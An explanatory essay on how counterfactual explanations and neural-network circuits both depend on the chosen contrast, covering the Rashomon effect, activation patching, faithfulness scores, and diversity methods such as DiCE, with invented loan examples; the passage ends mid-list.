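# Many valid counterfactual explanations, many valid circuits: how explanations depend on the chosen contrast

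## What are counterfactual explanations and circuits?

A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of an input that receives a different decision from a machine-learning model and is offered as an explanation of the original decision. Such explanations come from explainable AI, a field that tries to make automated decisions understandable to the people they affect, and they do not examine the inside of the model. A circuit is a subgraph of a neural network's components and connections that, according to the researchers who found it, produces a particular behaviour of the network. Circuits are studied in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computation inside the network. Researchers in both fields alter an input and observe what changes.

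### A refused loan

The standard example comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. A bank's software turns down a loan application from someone who earns £30,000 a year. The counterfactual explanation is that the applicant would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. In general, such an explanation states that the model returned score p because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have returned score p′ if those variables had had certain other values. Wachter and colleagues wanted these statements to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. The bank doesn't have to reveal how its software works. Anyone who can query the model's predictions can search for a counterfactual, as Dandl and Molnar point out in the chapter on counterfactuals in Molnar's textbook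 *Interpretable Machine Learning*.

Given a model f and an original application x, a changed application x′ is *valid* if f(x′) is the decision the applicant wanted and f(x) is not. If the software never penalises extra income, £90,000 is as valid as £45,000 but much less helpful, so Wachter and colleagues add that an ideal counterfactual changes as little as possible. They call this the "closest possible world". Closeness is separate from validity and depends on how one measures distance between applications.

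Validity also concerns only the model. A counterfactual explains the model's prediction, and the feature values cause that prediction whether or not a higher income makes people better at repaying loans.

One decision usually has several valid counterfactuals. In Dandl and Molnar's version of the loan example, Peter would have got his loan if he earned 10,000 more a year, or if he had fewer credit cards and had not defaulted five years ago. *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (2023) reports that different search algorithms also tend to return different counterfactuals.

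### Why P rather than Q?

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that a why-question comes with a contrast class, a set of alternatives to what happened, which is usually unstated and supplied by context. The usual shorthand is "why P rather than Q?", where P is the *fact* and Q the *foil*. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) gives the example "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty", which is a good answer if the foil is drinking nothing. If the foil is drinking tea, that doesn't answer the question, but "because he hates tea" does.

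Peter Lipton turned this into a rule, which *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) quotes as the Difference Condition. Under this rule, an explanation of why P rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q, so causes common to both do not explain the contrast.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Tim Miller's review of social science research on explanation, describes a toy classifier that identifies arthropods from five features: legs, stinger, number of eyes, compound eyes and wings. Miller uses it for a slightly different purpose, but it also illustrates *contrast dependence*, which means that questions with different contrasts have different answers. In the classifier, a fly differs from a beetle only in having five eyes instead of two, and from a bee only in having no stinger and two wings instead of four. So "why a fly rather than a beetle?"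 and "why a fly rather than a bee?" have correct answers with nothing in common, though the animal and the classifier are the same.

Why is it a fly rather than a spider? The two differ in legs, number of eyes, compound eyes and wings, and a correct answer could cite any of the four. Having several good answers for the same foil is called *multiplicity*. It is easy to confuse with contrast dependence if one sees only a set of explanations that don't match.

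*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports that the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben doubts that explanation has to be contrastive. He thinks traditional theories can handle contrasts well, which makes the contrastive turn interesting but unnecessary. This disagreement matters little for the loan, because the definition already includes the contrast between "refused" and "approved".

### Two meanings of "Rashomon"

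Writers on machine learning often use the name *Rashomon*, but for two different things. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which witnesses to the same death tell very different stories about it.

The older use of "Rashomon effect" comes from Breiman's *Statistical Modeling* (2001), where it means that many different models often fit one dataset about equally well. Suppose a statistician wants the best linear regression that uses five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 possible subsets, and typically many of them come within 1% of the lowest error. Breiman gave three such equations as an illustration, and only one variable appears in more than one of them. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data, starting from different random weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon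 Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, still uses the term in this sense.

*Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) defines model multiplicity more formally. Two models belong to the same *Rashomon set* if they differ by no more than a chosen threshold on every performance measure that matters. Models in the same set exhibit *model multiplicity* if they differ by more than a threshold on something else, such as their predictions for individual people.

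Dandl and Molnar use "Rashomon effect" for Peter's situation, in which one decision by one model has many counterfactuals. *Why Here and Not There?* (Artelt, Schulz and Hammer, 2022) uses the term the same way. Dandl and Molnar also call the counterfactuals contradictory, since one might recommend changing feature A while another leaves A alone and changes B. This seems too strong, because "more income would have been enough" and "fewer cards and no default would have been enough" can both be true of the same software. Breiman's three equations, by contrast, do conflict, because at most one of them can be the right account of how the data came about.

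The two effects can compound. Ganesh and colleagues note that a counterfactual computed for one model in a Rashomon set often fails on another, so an applicant who makes the suggested changes may still be rejected if the bank retrains its model before the second application. But circuit research studies a single, fixed trained network, so Peter's case is the relevant precedent for circuits, not Breiman's.

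### Circuits and activation patching

Most recent work on circuits concerns transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. A transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the information at each position separately. These components all read from and add to a shared running total called the residual stream, so we can draw the model as a graph, with heads and MLPs as nodes and an edge wherever a later component reads what an earlier one wrote.

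Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, define a circuit as a sparse subgraph of this graph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task. They acknowledge that this definition depends on how one draws the graph, selects the edges and measures the recovery.

The most studied task is *indirect object identification*. For the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the right continuation is "Mary", the name that has occurred only once. Wang and colleagues worked out a circuit for this task by hand in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The score for the behaviour is the model's logit for "Mary" minus its logit for "John". A logit is the raw number the model assigns to a word as a continuation, and a higher logit means the word is more likely.

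Activation patching is the main tool for finding which components matter. It replaces a component's activation in one run with its value from another run, and it takes three runs of the model.

1. In the *clean run*, the researcher feeds in the John-and-Mary prompt and saves the activation of every component.
2. In the *corrupted run*, the researcher feeds in an altered prompt and saves those activations too. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, give the usual choice for this task, the same sentence with three different names: "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". No name occurs twice, so there is no correct completion. The score is still the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", and it should come out near zero.
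3. In the *patched run*, the researcher runs one of the two prompts again but overwrites a chosen component's activation with the value saved from the other, lets the rest of the computation proceed, and looks at the score.

The third step can go in either direction. In *noising*, we run the model on the clean prompt and insert an activation from the corrupted prompt. If the score drops sharply, the component was necessary. In *denoising*, we run the model on the corrupted prompt and insert an activation from the clean prompt. If the model answers "Mary" again, restoring that component was sufficient.

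*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains why noising and denoising aren't symmetric. If a component C produces the right output only when A and B both carry the right signal, noising any of the three breaks the output, so noising finds them all. Denoising A alone doesn't restore the output, because B is still wrong, and denoising B alone fails for the same reason. Denoising one component at a time therefore finds only C.

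If instead either A or B is enough, the situation reverses, and noising misses them. This second arrangement occurs in practice. In the indirect-object circuit, when researchers disable one of the heads that copy the right name to the output, backup heads that had been doing little start copying it.

Patching one component at a time identifies components that may belong to the circuit. ACDC, the best-known automated method, extends this idea by repeatedly removing the edges whose removal affects the output least. To test a finished circuit, researchers usually run the clean prompt, replace every activation outside the circuit, and check whether the model still outputs "Mary".

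### What goes in place of the missing activations

Replacing an activation requires something to replace it with, and the rule that settles this is the *corruption scheme*. Three are common.

*Zero ablation* replaces the activation with zeros. It is the simplest option but hard to defend in principle, because zero has no special meaning in the network and can push it into states it never reaches on ordinary text. *Mean ablation* uses the component's average activation over a dataset, which someone has to choose. *Resample ablation* uses the activation from another real input, such as the Gary, Nora and Naomi prompt, so it is the same as activation patching. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends corrupted prompts from the same distribution as the clean ones, largely because other prompts can also push the network into unusual states.

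The last two schemes delete only the information that varies across the inputs and preserve whatever is constant, as Miller and colleagues explain. The two shopping prompts have the same template, so the swap preserves the grammar, the store and the flowers. It removes the particular names and the fact that one of them occurs twice. A component that deals only with grammar will look unimportant under this corruption, however much the model relies on it. The choice of corruption can therefore change which circuit is found, as Makou and colleagues also observe.

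### Faithfulness

The test needs a number. Faithfulness is the share of the full model's behaviour that remains when everything outside the circuit has been replaced:

$$F = \frac{\text{circuit score} - \text{corrupted score}}{\text{full-model score} - \text{corrupted score}}$$

The corrupted score is the score when *every* component has its replacement value, so it serves as the floor. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count letters, uses the same fraction to measure single patches.

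In an invented example of the indirect-object task, the full model's logit for "Mary" is 4.0 higher than its logit for "John". This difference is 0.5 with everything corrupted and 3.3 with only the circuit intact, so the circuit's faithfulness is F = (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8. A circuit is *valid* if it passes a stated faithfulness threshold under a stated test, so this one is valid at a threshold of 0.75 but not at 0.9.

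Not all published scores use this formula. The version that Miller and colleagues describe for Wang's circuit divides the circuit's score by the full model's without the subtraction. With the numbers above, this gives 82.5%, which is close to the normalised result, but an empty circuit would also score 12.5%. Even the normalised score is only loosely a "share", because F can exceed 1 if some of the omitted components were pushing the model towards the wrong name.

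The whole model trivially scores F = 1, so a circuit is only interesting if it is small. But Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers typically don't claim to have found the *smallest* set of components that works, and the formula allows two quite different subgraphs to both score 0.8.

### Do circuits multiply too?

Despite this, as Makou and colleagues point out, researchers have tended to speak of "the" indirect-object circuit. This raises the question of whether a task can have many valid circuits, just as Peter's loan has many valid counterfactuals. It also raises the question of why two circuits for the same task might differ. Researchers may have used different corrupted inputs and so tested for different things, as with the fly against the beetle and the fly against the bee. Or several circuits may be equally valid under the same corruption, as with the fly against the spider.

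The other question is whether either of two remedies long used in explainable AI would help someone who has found many valid circuits. Wachter and colleagues suggested giving people several diverse counterfactuals instead of one, and Breiman suggested combining models when there are too many good ones.

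## Why does one decision have many valid counterfactuals, and who picks among them?

Many inputs usually lie on the other side of a model's decision boundary, and all of them are valid counterfactuals. A method that returns only one needs a rule for choosing it, and many later methods start from Wachter and colleagues' preference for the one closest to the original input.

### Searching for the closest counterfactual

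To train a classifier, one adjusts its weights until its outputs match the labels in the training data. Wachter and colleagues turn this around. They hold the weights fixed and adjust the input until the output matches a target. Given a model f, an original input x and a wanted output y′, they look for the input x′ that solves

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x')$$

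The first term penalises missing the target, λ sets the weight of that penalty, and d(x, x′) is the distance from the original. With a small λ, the best x′ stays close to x and may not change the decision, so in practice they solve for x′, increase λ and solve again until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

As a first choice of distance they suggest

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k \frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

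where MAD stands for median absolute deviation, a measure of how far people in the dataset typically are from the median on feature k. Dividing by it makes a change cheaper in a feature that varies a lot. Adding up absolute changes, instead of squared ones, also tends to produce answers that alter a few features and leave the rest alone, which makes them easier to put into a sentence.

If f is a neural network, the inputs with the desired output may form several separate regions, and the search for the closest one can get stuck in a local minimum, a point that is better than those nearby but not the best overall. Wachter and colleagues therefore run the search from several random starting points and keep the best result. They add that the other minima found this way could serve as a set of diverse counterfactuals.

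### An applicant with three ways to get the loan

A small invented example shows how much the rule leaves open. A bank computes

score = 0.5 × income + savings − 2 × debts

with income and savings in thousands of pounds and debts as the number of outstanding debts. It approves anyone who scores 26 or more. An applicant with an income of 40, savings of 10 and 5 debts scores 20 + 10 − 10 = 20, so she is 6 points short. Any one of these changes would be enough:

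- £12,000 more income
- £6,000 more savings
- three fewer debts

Adding £6,000 to income and £3,000 to savings would also change the decision, as would adding £100,000 to income alone. The valid counterfactuals are all the inputs on one side of a plane.

Asking for the smallest change rules out the extra £100,000, but we still need a way to compare £12,000 of income with three debts. If we measure money in thousands of pounds and compare the numbers 12, 6 and 3, the change in debts is the smallest. If the bank records money in tens of thousands of pounds, the same three changes become 1.2, 0.6 and 3, and the change in savings is the smallest, although the applicant and the model are the same.

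Dividing each change by its feature's typical spread solves the problem of units. If the spreads of income, savings and debts are 12, 4 and 2, the scaled changes are 1.0, 1.5 and 1.5, so the income change is the smallest whatever units the bank uses. But the ranking now depends on whose data is used to calculate the spreads. In a population where savings have a spread of 8, the scaled savings change is 0.75, which is smaller than the income change.

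Counterfactuals can also tie. If the applicant can't raise her income, four changes are each at a distance of 1.5: more savings alone, fewer debts alone, £4,000 more savings with one debt fewer, and £2,000 more savings with two debts fewer. Minimising distance doesn't determine which of the four to choose.

The way of combining several changes into one distance matters too. Straight-line distance, which squares the changes before adding them, prefers to spread a change over all the features:

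| Distance measure | Income (£1,000s) | Savings (£1,000s) | Number of debts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of changes, raw units | no change | no change | −3 |
| Sum of changes, scaled | +12 | no change | no change |
| Straight line, raw units | +0.57 | +1.14 | −2.29 |
| Straight line, scaled | +6.35 | +1.41 | −0.71 |

Each row is the correct answer for its distance measure, even though nobody can pay off 0.71 of a debt.

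Wachter and colleagues had the same problem with real data. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their score on the law school entrance exam (the LSAT) and their race, then searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With unscaled straight-line distance, the search assigned students fractional and negative values for race. After they restricted race to "white" or "black", the same distance produced a counterfactual in which one student had a grade average of −1.6. Grade averages span a much smaller range than exam scores, so changing them added little to the distance.

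For a black student with a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28, the unscaled distance produced a counterfactual with a grade average of 5.3, an exam score of 28.9, and race changed to white. The distance weighted by MAD produced one that kept the grade average at 3.3, raised the exam score to 33.5, and also changed race to white. The second explanation is clearly better, but the improvement came from the distance measure, since the network was the same.

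### Minimal sets of features

One can also define "minimal" without measuring distance. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, treat an explanation as a set of features. They choose a replacement value for every feature in advance, such as the population average. A set counts as an explanation if replacing all of its features changes the decision but replacing only some of them never does. They call the second condition irreducibility, and it keeps out superfluous features.

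Suppose the average borrower at the invented bank has an income of 50, savings of 14 and three debts. Replacing our applicant's income with the average adds 5 points to her score, replacing her savings adds 4, and replacing her number of debts adds 4. No single replacement adds the 6 points she needs, but any two do. So there are three irreducible explanations, one for each pair of features. Replacing all three features also gets her the loan, but that set isn't irreducible because any two of the replacements are enough.

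A decision can have many more explanations when the model uses more features. No irreducible set contains another, so a theorem in combinatorics limits their number to 924 for twelve features, though real lists are shorter. Fernández-Loría and colleagues trained a model with twelve features on loans from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lender, and simulated a system that refuses anyone whose predicted probability of default is above 23%. One refused applicant had six explanations and another had fifteen. The only explanation on both lists was that the loan was too large.

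They then replaced feature values with predictions based on the applicant's other features, instead of with the population average. The predictions came from a regression model fitted to applicants whom the system would approve. This left one explanation instead of fifteen, that annual income was $32,926 lower than expected. The size of the loan no longer appeared because similar applicants had asked for similar amounts.

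The fifteen explanations are a case of multiplicity, because they all answer the same question of which differences from the average borrower led to the refusal. The drop from fifteen to one is a case of contrast dependence, because the applicant is now compared with similar applicants who were approved. The two lists differ because the question changed, though someone who saw only the lists might conclude that the method is unstable.

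### How much do the algorithms disagree?

*Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* measured this on 40 tabular datasets, with a random forest and a neural network trained on each. For 200 decisions per model, it collected explanations from ten counterfactual algorithms and two other methods, 192,000 explanations in total. The other two methods were SHAP, which gives each feature an importance weight, and Anchors, which looks for if-then rules under which a prediction stays the same.

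In one example from census data, a model predicted that a 26-year-old widow who works in repairs for a local government does not earn more than $50,000 a year. One algorithm found no counterfactual. Two versions of an algorithm called NICE changed only her capital gains, from 0 to $8,614. DiCE changed her age to 50 and her capital gains to $28,533. SEDC turned her into a 39-year-old man with a master's degree who has never married and whose family role is "wife". This counterfactual is valid because the model predicts that such a person earns more than $50,000.

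The study compares algorithms by the features they change. *Feature disagreement* is the share of one algorithm's changed features that another algorithm does not change. For the widow, CFproto changed ten of the 14 features and WIT changed seven, with five in common. CFproto's disagreement with WIT is 5/10, or 50%, and WIT's disagreement with CFproto is 2/7, or 29%. The Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared features by the number that either algorithm changed, gives a single figure of 5/12, or 0.42. Across the datasets, with the random forest, 87% of the features that GeCo changed were absent from CBR's explanations, while disagreement between the two sparsest versions of NICE was 8%.

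Two other measures describe what someone could do with access to all the algorithms. *Feature span* is the share of a dataset's features that at least one algorithm changes. *Feature exclusion* is the share that at least one algorithm leaves unchanged.

| Average over 40 datasets | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Feature exclusion, all ten algorithms | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Feature span, all ten algorithms | 62.1% | 63.3% |
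| Feature span, six algorithms that aim for plausible inputs | 57.5% | 59.2% |
| Feature span, four algorithms that aim only for small changes | 37.4% | 35.6% |

Span ranged from about 20% to 100% across datasets. The kind of model hardly mattered, since the results for random forests and neural networks had a correlation above 99%.

The exclusion figure is less striking than it sounds, because a feature counts as excluded if just one algorithm in ten omits it, and the sparsest algorithm changes only about 15% of the features in a typical case. The span figure probably overstates how many different explanations there are. GeCo changes about 74% of the features on average, and many of these changes may be unnecessary. In the widow's case, one version of NICE changed her race, her age, her hours of work and several other things, and also raised her capital gains to $8,614. The sparser versions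 showed that this increase was enough, so the change of race was unnecessary. If the study had first reduced every explanation to an irreducible one, the algorithms would probably have disagreed less, but the Lending Club applicant with fifteen irreducible explanations shows that some disagreement would have remained.

### Choosing an explanation that hides a feature

Three of the ten algorithms left both the widow's race and her sex unchanged. *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* points out that a lender that wants to conceal its use of such features can adopt one of these algorithms, without tampering with the search or constraining it. An exclusion rate of 99.6% means that for nearly any feature a lender wants to hide, at least one of the ten algorithms will give an explanation that leaves it out.

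The invented bank can do the same. Suppose its formula also gives men 6 extra points. Our applicant is a woman, so she still scores 20, and "you would have got the loan if you were a man" is now a valid counterfactual. "You would have got the loan with £12,000 more income" is also valid, and the bank can send her only that one without saying anything false.

Wachter and colleagues saw this limit in their law school example. The counterfactuals changed race for black students but not for white students, although the same network had scored both groups. If the closest counterfactual changes a person's race, the model's treatment of that person depends on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant. The first inference holds only for the closest counterfactual, because a search for the smallest change should leave out any change that isn't needed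 to alter the decision. A padded counterfactual, like the one NICE produced for the widow, can include an unnecessary change of race.

A lender can reach the same result through the distance measure. If the lender assigns a very large distance to changing sex, the search will never return a counterfactual that changes it. This would look considerate, because it spares applicants advice they can't follow.

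The freedom to choose among valid counterfactuals can do harm when the person giving the explanation and the person receiving it have conflicting interests. A doctor and a patient usually want the same thing from an explanation, so having several to choose from is welcome. But a bank that has refused a loan may prefer the explanation that is hardest to challenge.

### What even an honest lender has to assume

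Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) argue in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that choosing well is hard even with good intentions. They identify four assumptions that people who give such explanations tend to make without noticing.

One assumption is that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. Suppose an applicant could get credit with $5,000 more income or with six more months in the same job. If a raise would take six months of gruelling work, just staying in the job for six months makes more sense. If the applicant needs the money now and could move to a better-paid job tomorrow, income seems the right thing to mention. But a new job resets the length of employment, so the applicant may follow the advice and still be refused. An applicant who waits for a raise also gains length of employment, so a smaller raise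 than the explanation mentions may be enough.

The invented bank's advice can fail in the same way. The bank tells the applicant to have three fewer debts. If she pays them off with £6,000 of her savings, she gains 6 points for the debts and loses 6 for the savings, so her score is still 20. The counterfactual was true, but it was based on her savings staying the same.

Another assumption is that the distribution of the training data can put features on a common scale, as the spreads of 12, 4 and 2 did in the example. Those spreads measure how much savings vary among the bank's customers, which is a poor guide to how hard it is for this woman to save.

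Explanations also tend to ignore that a change that helps with the loan may harm other parts of a person's life. And they assume that the model is stable, monotonic and limited to two outcomes. The model isn't stable if the bank retrains it before the second application, as in the earlier case. If the model isn't monotonic, the applicant can overshoot, because an increase that helps at first may eventually lower her score. And there are more than two outcomes if the bank can also approve the loan at a worse interest rate.

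A lender could choose better counterfactuals for each applicant if it knew more about their circumstances, but it would have to pry into their lives to find out. Without that knowledge, it has to guess what is best for them, which Barocas and colleagues describe as "paternalism in the name of autonomy".

They also compare counterfactuals with the "principal reasons" that American lenders must give when they refuse credit, usually no more than four. Official guidance suggests finding these by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed. Both methods find the applicant's largest shortfall rather than the nearest way across the decision boundary, and the largest shortfall may be quite different from the easiest thing to fix. A person who receives only a counterfactual might get useful advice without learning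 what counted most against her.

### Is the choice arbitrary?

*Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* refers to the "arbitrariness" of the methods. The word fits some of the cases above better than others.

Valid counterfactuals can all be true together, as Peter's were, so calling them "arbitrary" is wrong if the word means unfounded. The same study stresses that disagreement between them doesn't make any of them incorrect. An importance weight, by contrast, can be large for a feature that has almost no influence on the decision.

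If it means that nothing relevant settled the choice, it fits the ties, the random starting points and the comparison in raw units, where the winner depended on whether the bank counted in thousands or tens of thousands. It fits the scaled distance less well, because dividing by the spread has a reason, though one that concerns the dataset and not the applicant. It doesn't fit at all when the bank carefully chooses an explanation that hides its preference for men.

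The model and the decision determine which counterfactuals are valid, but not which one to report, so the choice of explanation is *underdetermined*. That choice may depend on a random seed, a convention about distance, the applicant's needs or the bank's interests.

### Ranking explanations by relevance

Some writers on explainable AI see the large number of counterfactuals as a drawback. Fernández-Loría and colleagues reply that it is "not necessarily problematic", for two reasons.

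A list of counterfactuals contains information that a single summary loses. Suppose that only the loan amount and the income can vary for the Lending Club applicant with fifteen explanations. Under the 23% threshold, changing either one is enough, so there are two explanations. If the lender lowers its threshold by 2.5 percentage points, the applicant has to change both, so there is one explanation with two features. SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over all the orders in which features can be added, gives each feature a weight of 0.5 in both situations. An applicant would want to know whether changing one feature is enough or both have to change, which the list shows.

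The other reason is that one can rank the list, and someone who wants only one explanation can take the first. Fernández-Loría and colleagues assign a cost to changing each feature and search first for the sets that move the score most per unit of cost. The cost can stand for anything that makes an explanation less useful. In one of their case studies, a model guesses from people's Facebook Likes whether they are over 50, so that a firm can target them with an advertisement. For one user, the shortest-first search first returned two fairly obscure pages, one of them a gossip page with 1,353 Likes in the data. When the researchers gave unpopular pages a high cost, the first explanation consisted of four pages, among them Pink Floyd and *American Idol*. This explanation is twice as long, but the user is more likely to recognise the pages in it.

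This is a good answer to the complaint that there are too many explanations, but a weaker one to the question of who picks, because someone has to write the cost function. Fernández-Loría and colleagues discuss a system that warns a man that he has a high risk of a heart attack. Telling him that he wouldn't have been warned if he weren't male doesn't help him, so they suggest giving gender an infinite cost, which makes the search recommend changes to his daily habits instead. This setting is sensible for the patient, but at the invented bank it removes the one counterfactual that would show the applicant that the formula favours men.

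### Contesting a decision takes other counterfactuals, and more of them

Huang and Grote (2026) develop this objection most fully in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. They distinguish *recourse*, which helps a person get a better decision in future, from *contestability*, which means giving a person information they can use to demand that a past decision be revoked. Recourse requires features that the person can change, whereas contesting a decision usually requires features that the decision-maker should not have used, such as race, gender or age, which people mostly can't change. The two sets of features tend not to overlap, so one counterfactual can't be expected to serve both purposes.

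Their main example is Kyle Behm, a man with bipolar disorder who was turned down for low-skill service jobs after taking personality tests. To contest the rejection, he needs to know whether a better test result would have got him an interview. More work experience might also have got him one, but knowing that wouldn't support his complaint.

Huang and Grote also argue that the relevant counterfactual doesn't have to be the closest one. Suppose Kenji, a rejected applicant, would have got the job with one more year of experience, and the chosen distance measure ranks this as the smallest change. Suppose he would also have got it if he were white. They say he should be able to challenge the decision on that ground, wherever the distance measure ranks it. They also don't think it is enough to give people the main reason for a decision, because Kenji would still have a case even if race wasn't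 the main reason.

The number of possible counterfactuals grows quickly with the number of features. Suppose the invented bank gives 3 extra points to white applicants and 3 to men, and our applicant is neither white nor a man. She would score 23 as a white woman or as a man who isn't white, so neither change alone gets her the loan. As a white man she would score 26 and get it. Checking race and gender one at a time would therefore miss the discrimination. To rule it out, one has to check every combination of changes, of which there are three for two yes-or-no features, 31 for five and 1,023 for ten.

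This argument is partly convincing. A computer can run 1,023 applications through a model very quickly, and the lender would only need to report the combinations that changed the decision. So exponential growth is not much of an obstacle while the list of forbidden features is short.

Other difficulties look more serious. Many models use something that correlates with race, such as a postcode, instead of race itself, so there is no race entry to change. The usefulness of a counterfactual also depends on facts the lender doesn't have. Behm had reports from earlier jobs showing that his condition hadn't affected his work. Another applicant with the same test result could receive the same counterfactual but have no such evidence.

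Sometimes the error is in the applicant's data rather than the model. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose mortgage application fails because the bank has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her. A counterfactual about that ratio would alert her to the mistake, since she would see that she already meets the requirement, but the bank might send her a different counterfactual. It would be simpler to show her the record and ask if it is correct.

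Ranking counterfactuals by relevance works if the person who writes the cost function knows what the recipient needs and wants to provide it. In a dispute, the lender often doesn't know what the applicant needs and may not want to provide it. Huang and Grote would therefore let the person who was refused choose a limited number of counterfactuals to test on the model, with a case worker's help.

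## Do diversity and aggregation solve the problem for counterfactual explanations?

If one decision has many valid counterfactuals, a lender can send the applicant several of them instead of one. A *diversity requirement* ensures that they differ from one another. *Aggregation* combines many counterfactuals into one. Either remedy could give people more options, make explanations more stable, or leave the lender less freedom to pick the explanation that suits it. A method can deliver one of these benefits without the others.

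### Scoring a set of counterfactuals

The most widely used method with a diversity requirement is DiCE, short for Diverse Counterfactual Explanations, which Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019) introduced in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*. It searches for k counterfactuals c₁, …, cₖ at the same time and scores the whole set:

$$\arg\min_{c_1,\dots,c_k}\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i}\mathrm{yloss}(f(c_i),y)\;+\;\frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_i \mathrm{dist}(c_i,x)\;-\;\lambda_2\det(K)$$

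The first two terms are Wachter and colleagues' penalties for missing the wanted decision y and for distance from the original input x. The last term rewards diversity. K is a table of similarities between the counterfactuals, with entries

$$K_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+\mathrm{dist}(c_i,c_j)}$$

so two identical counterfactuals have a similarity of 1, and the similarity falls towards 0 as they move apart. With two counterfactuals whose similarity is s, the determinant is

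$$\det\begin{pmatrix}1&s\\ s&1\end{pmatrix}=1-s^2$$

For two counterfactuals, the determinant of K is 0 if they are identical and close to 1 if they are far apart. For more than two, the determinant is 0 if any two are identical, because K then has two equal rows.

The table compares four pairs of counterfactuals that DiCE could return to the invented applicant who is 6 points short of a loan. Distance is again the sum of the scaled changes, and the weights are the ones Mothilal and colleagues use, λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 1. Every counterfactual lands exactly on the bank's threshold, so the first term is the same for all pairs and the table leaves it out. A lower total is better.

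| Pair of counterfactuals | Distance between them | Determinant | Average distance from applicant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £12,000 more income, twice | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| £12,000 more income; £11,400 more income with £300 more savings | 0.125 | 0.21 | 1.01 | 0.30 |
| £12,000 more income; £6,000 more savings | 2.5 | 0.92 | 1.25 | −0.29 |
| £6,000 more savings; three fewer debts | 3.0 | 0.94 | 1.50 | −0.19 |

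The near-duplicates in the second row are closer to the applicant than the pair in the third row, but they rank below it because their determinant is so low. The fourth pair is the most diverse, but it also ranks below the third because it requires more change.

Income and debts still tie with income and savings, so the objective doesn't determine whether she hears about savings or debts. The winning pair also depends on how distance is calculated. Mothilal and colleagues average the scaled changes over the features instead of adding them up. If we do the same, dividing every distance in the table by three, the fourth pair wins narrowly, at −0.50 against −0.49.

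### What DiCE achieves

Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on four datasets, with 500 decisions from each. Nearly all the counterfactuals it returned were valid and distinct, even when it generated ten at once. An ordinary search run from several random starting points did much worse on some of the data. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending with only one continuous feature, most of the ten counterfactuals from that search were invalid or duplicates. On the Lending Club loans, the DiCE sets were up to eleven times as diverse in their continuous features as those of the comparison methods. The drawback is that diverse counterfactuals have to lie further from the original input.

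Diverse options may not be useful. One model predicted that a 22-year-old single woman with a high-school education and a service job earns at most $50,000 a year. DiCE returned four counterfactuals for her, including a married 65-year-old man with a master's degree and a self-employed 34-year-old with a doctorate. In the same census data, more than a third of the counterfactuals that changed a person's education were infeasible, mostly because they added a degree without making the person older. Mothilal and colleagues filter out such cases afterwards.

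They also tried to measure whether the sets help someone understand the model. They had no human subjects, so they trained a simple classifier on the counterfactuals and the original input, and checked how well it predicted the model's decisions on nearby inputs. It did better than LIME, a standard method that fits a simple linear model around the input. But counterfactuals found without the diversity term did about as well on three of the four datasets, and two counterfactuals seemed to be nearly enough. So DiCE gives people more options, but by this measure they don't learn much more about the model.

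Recent papers still refer to DiCE. *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) uses it as a baseline, and *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) gives its definition as background.

### Forbidding earlier changes

A simpler way to get a different explanation is to forbid the previous one. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (Russell, 2019) does this for linear classifiers. The method finds the closest counterfactual, adds a rule against each change in it, and searches again. If a new rule leaves no counterfactual, the method drops that rule. It stops when the search returns the same explanation twice.

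For our applicant, the method first returns £12,000 more income and then forbids changes to income. Four counterfactuals now tie for second place. If the search returns £6,000 more savings, it forbids changes to savings too, finds three fewer debts, and stops with a list of three single changes. But it might return the mixed option of £4,000 more savings and one fewer debt. It would then forbid changes to savings, try to forbid changes to debts, and drop that last rule because no other feature is left to change. The next explanation would be three fewer debts, and the list would end without showing the applicant that more savings alone would have been enough.

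Russell's main success is on the law school data, where Wachter and colleagues had found counterfactuals that changed race for black students only. One white student had an exam score of 39.0 and a grade average of 3.1, and Russell's classifier predicted above-average first-year grades. The method gave three ways in which the prediction would have been below average:

- an exam score of 33.9
- a grade average of 2.5
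- being black

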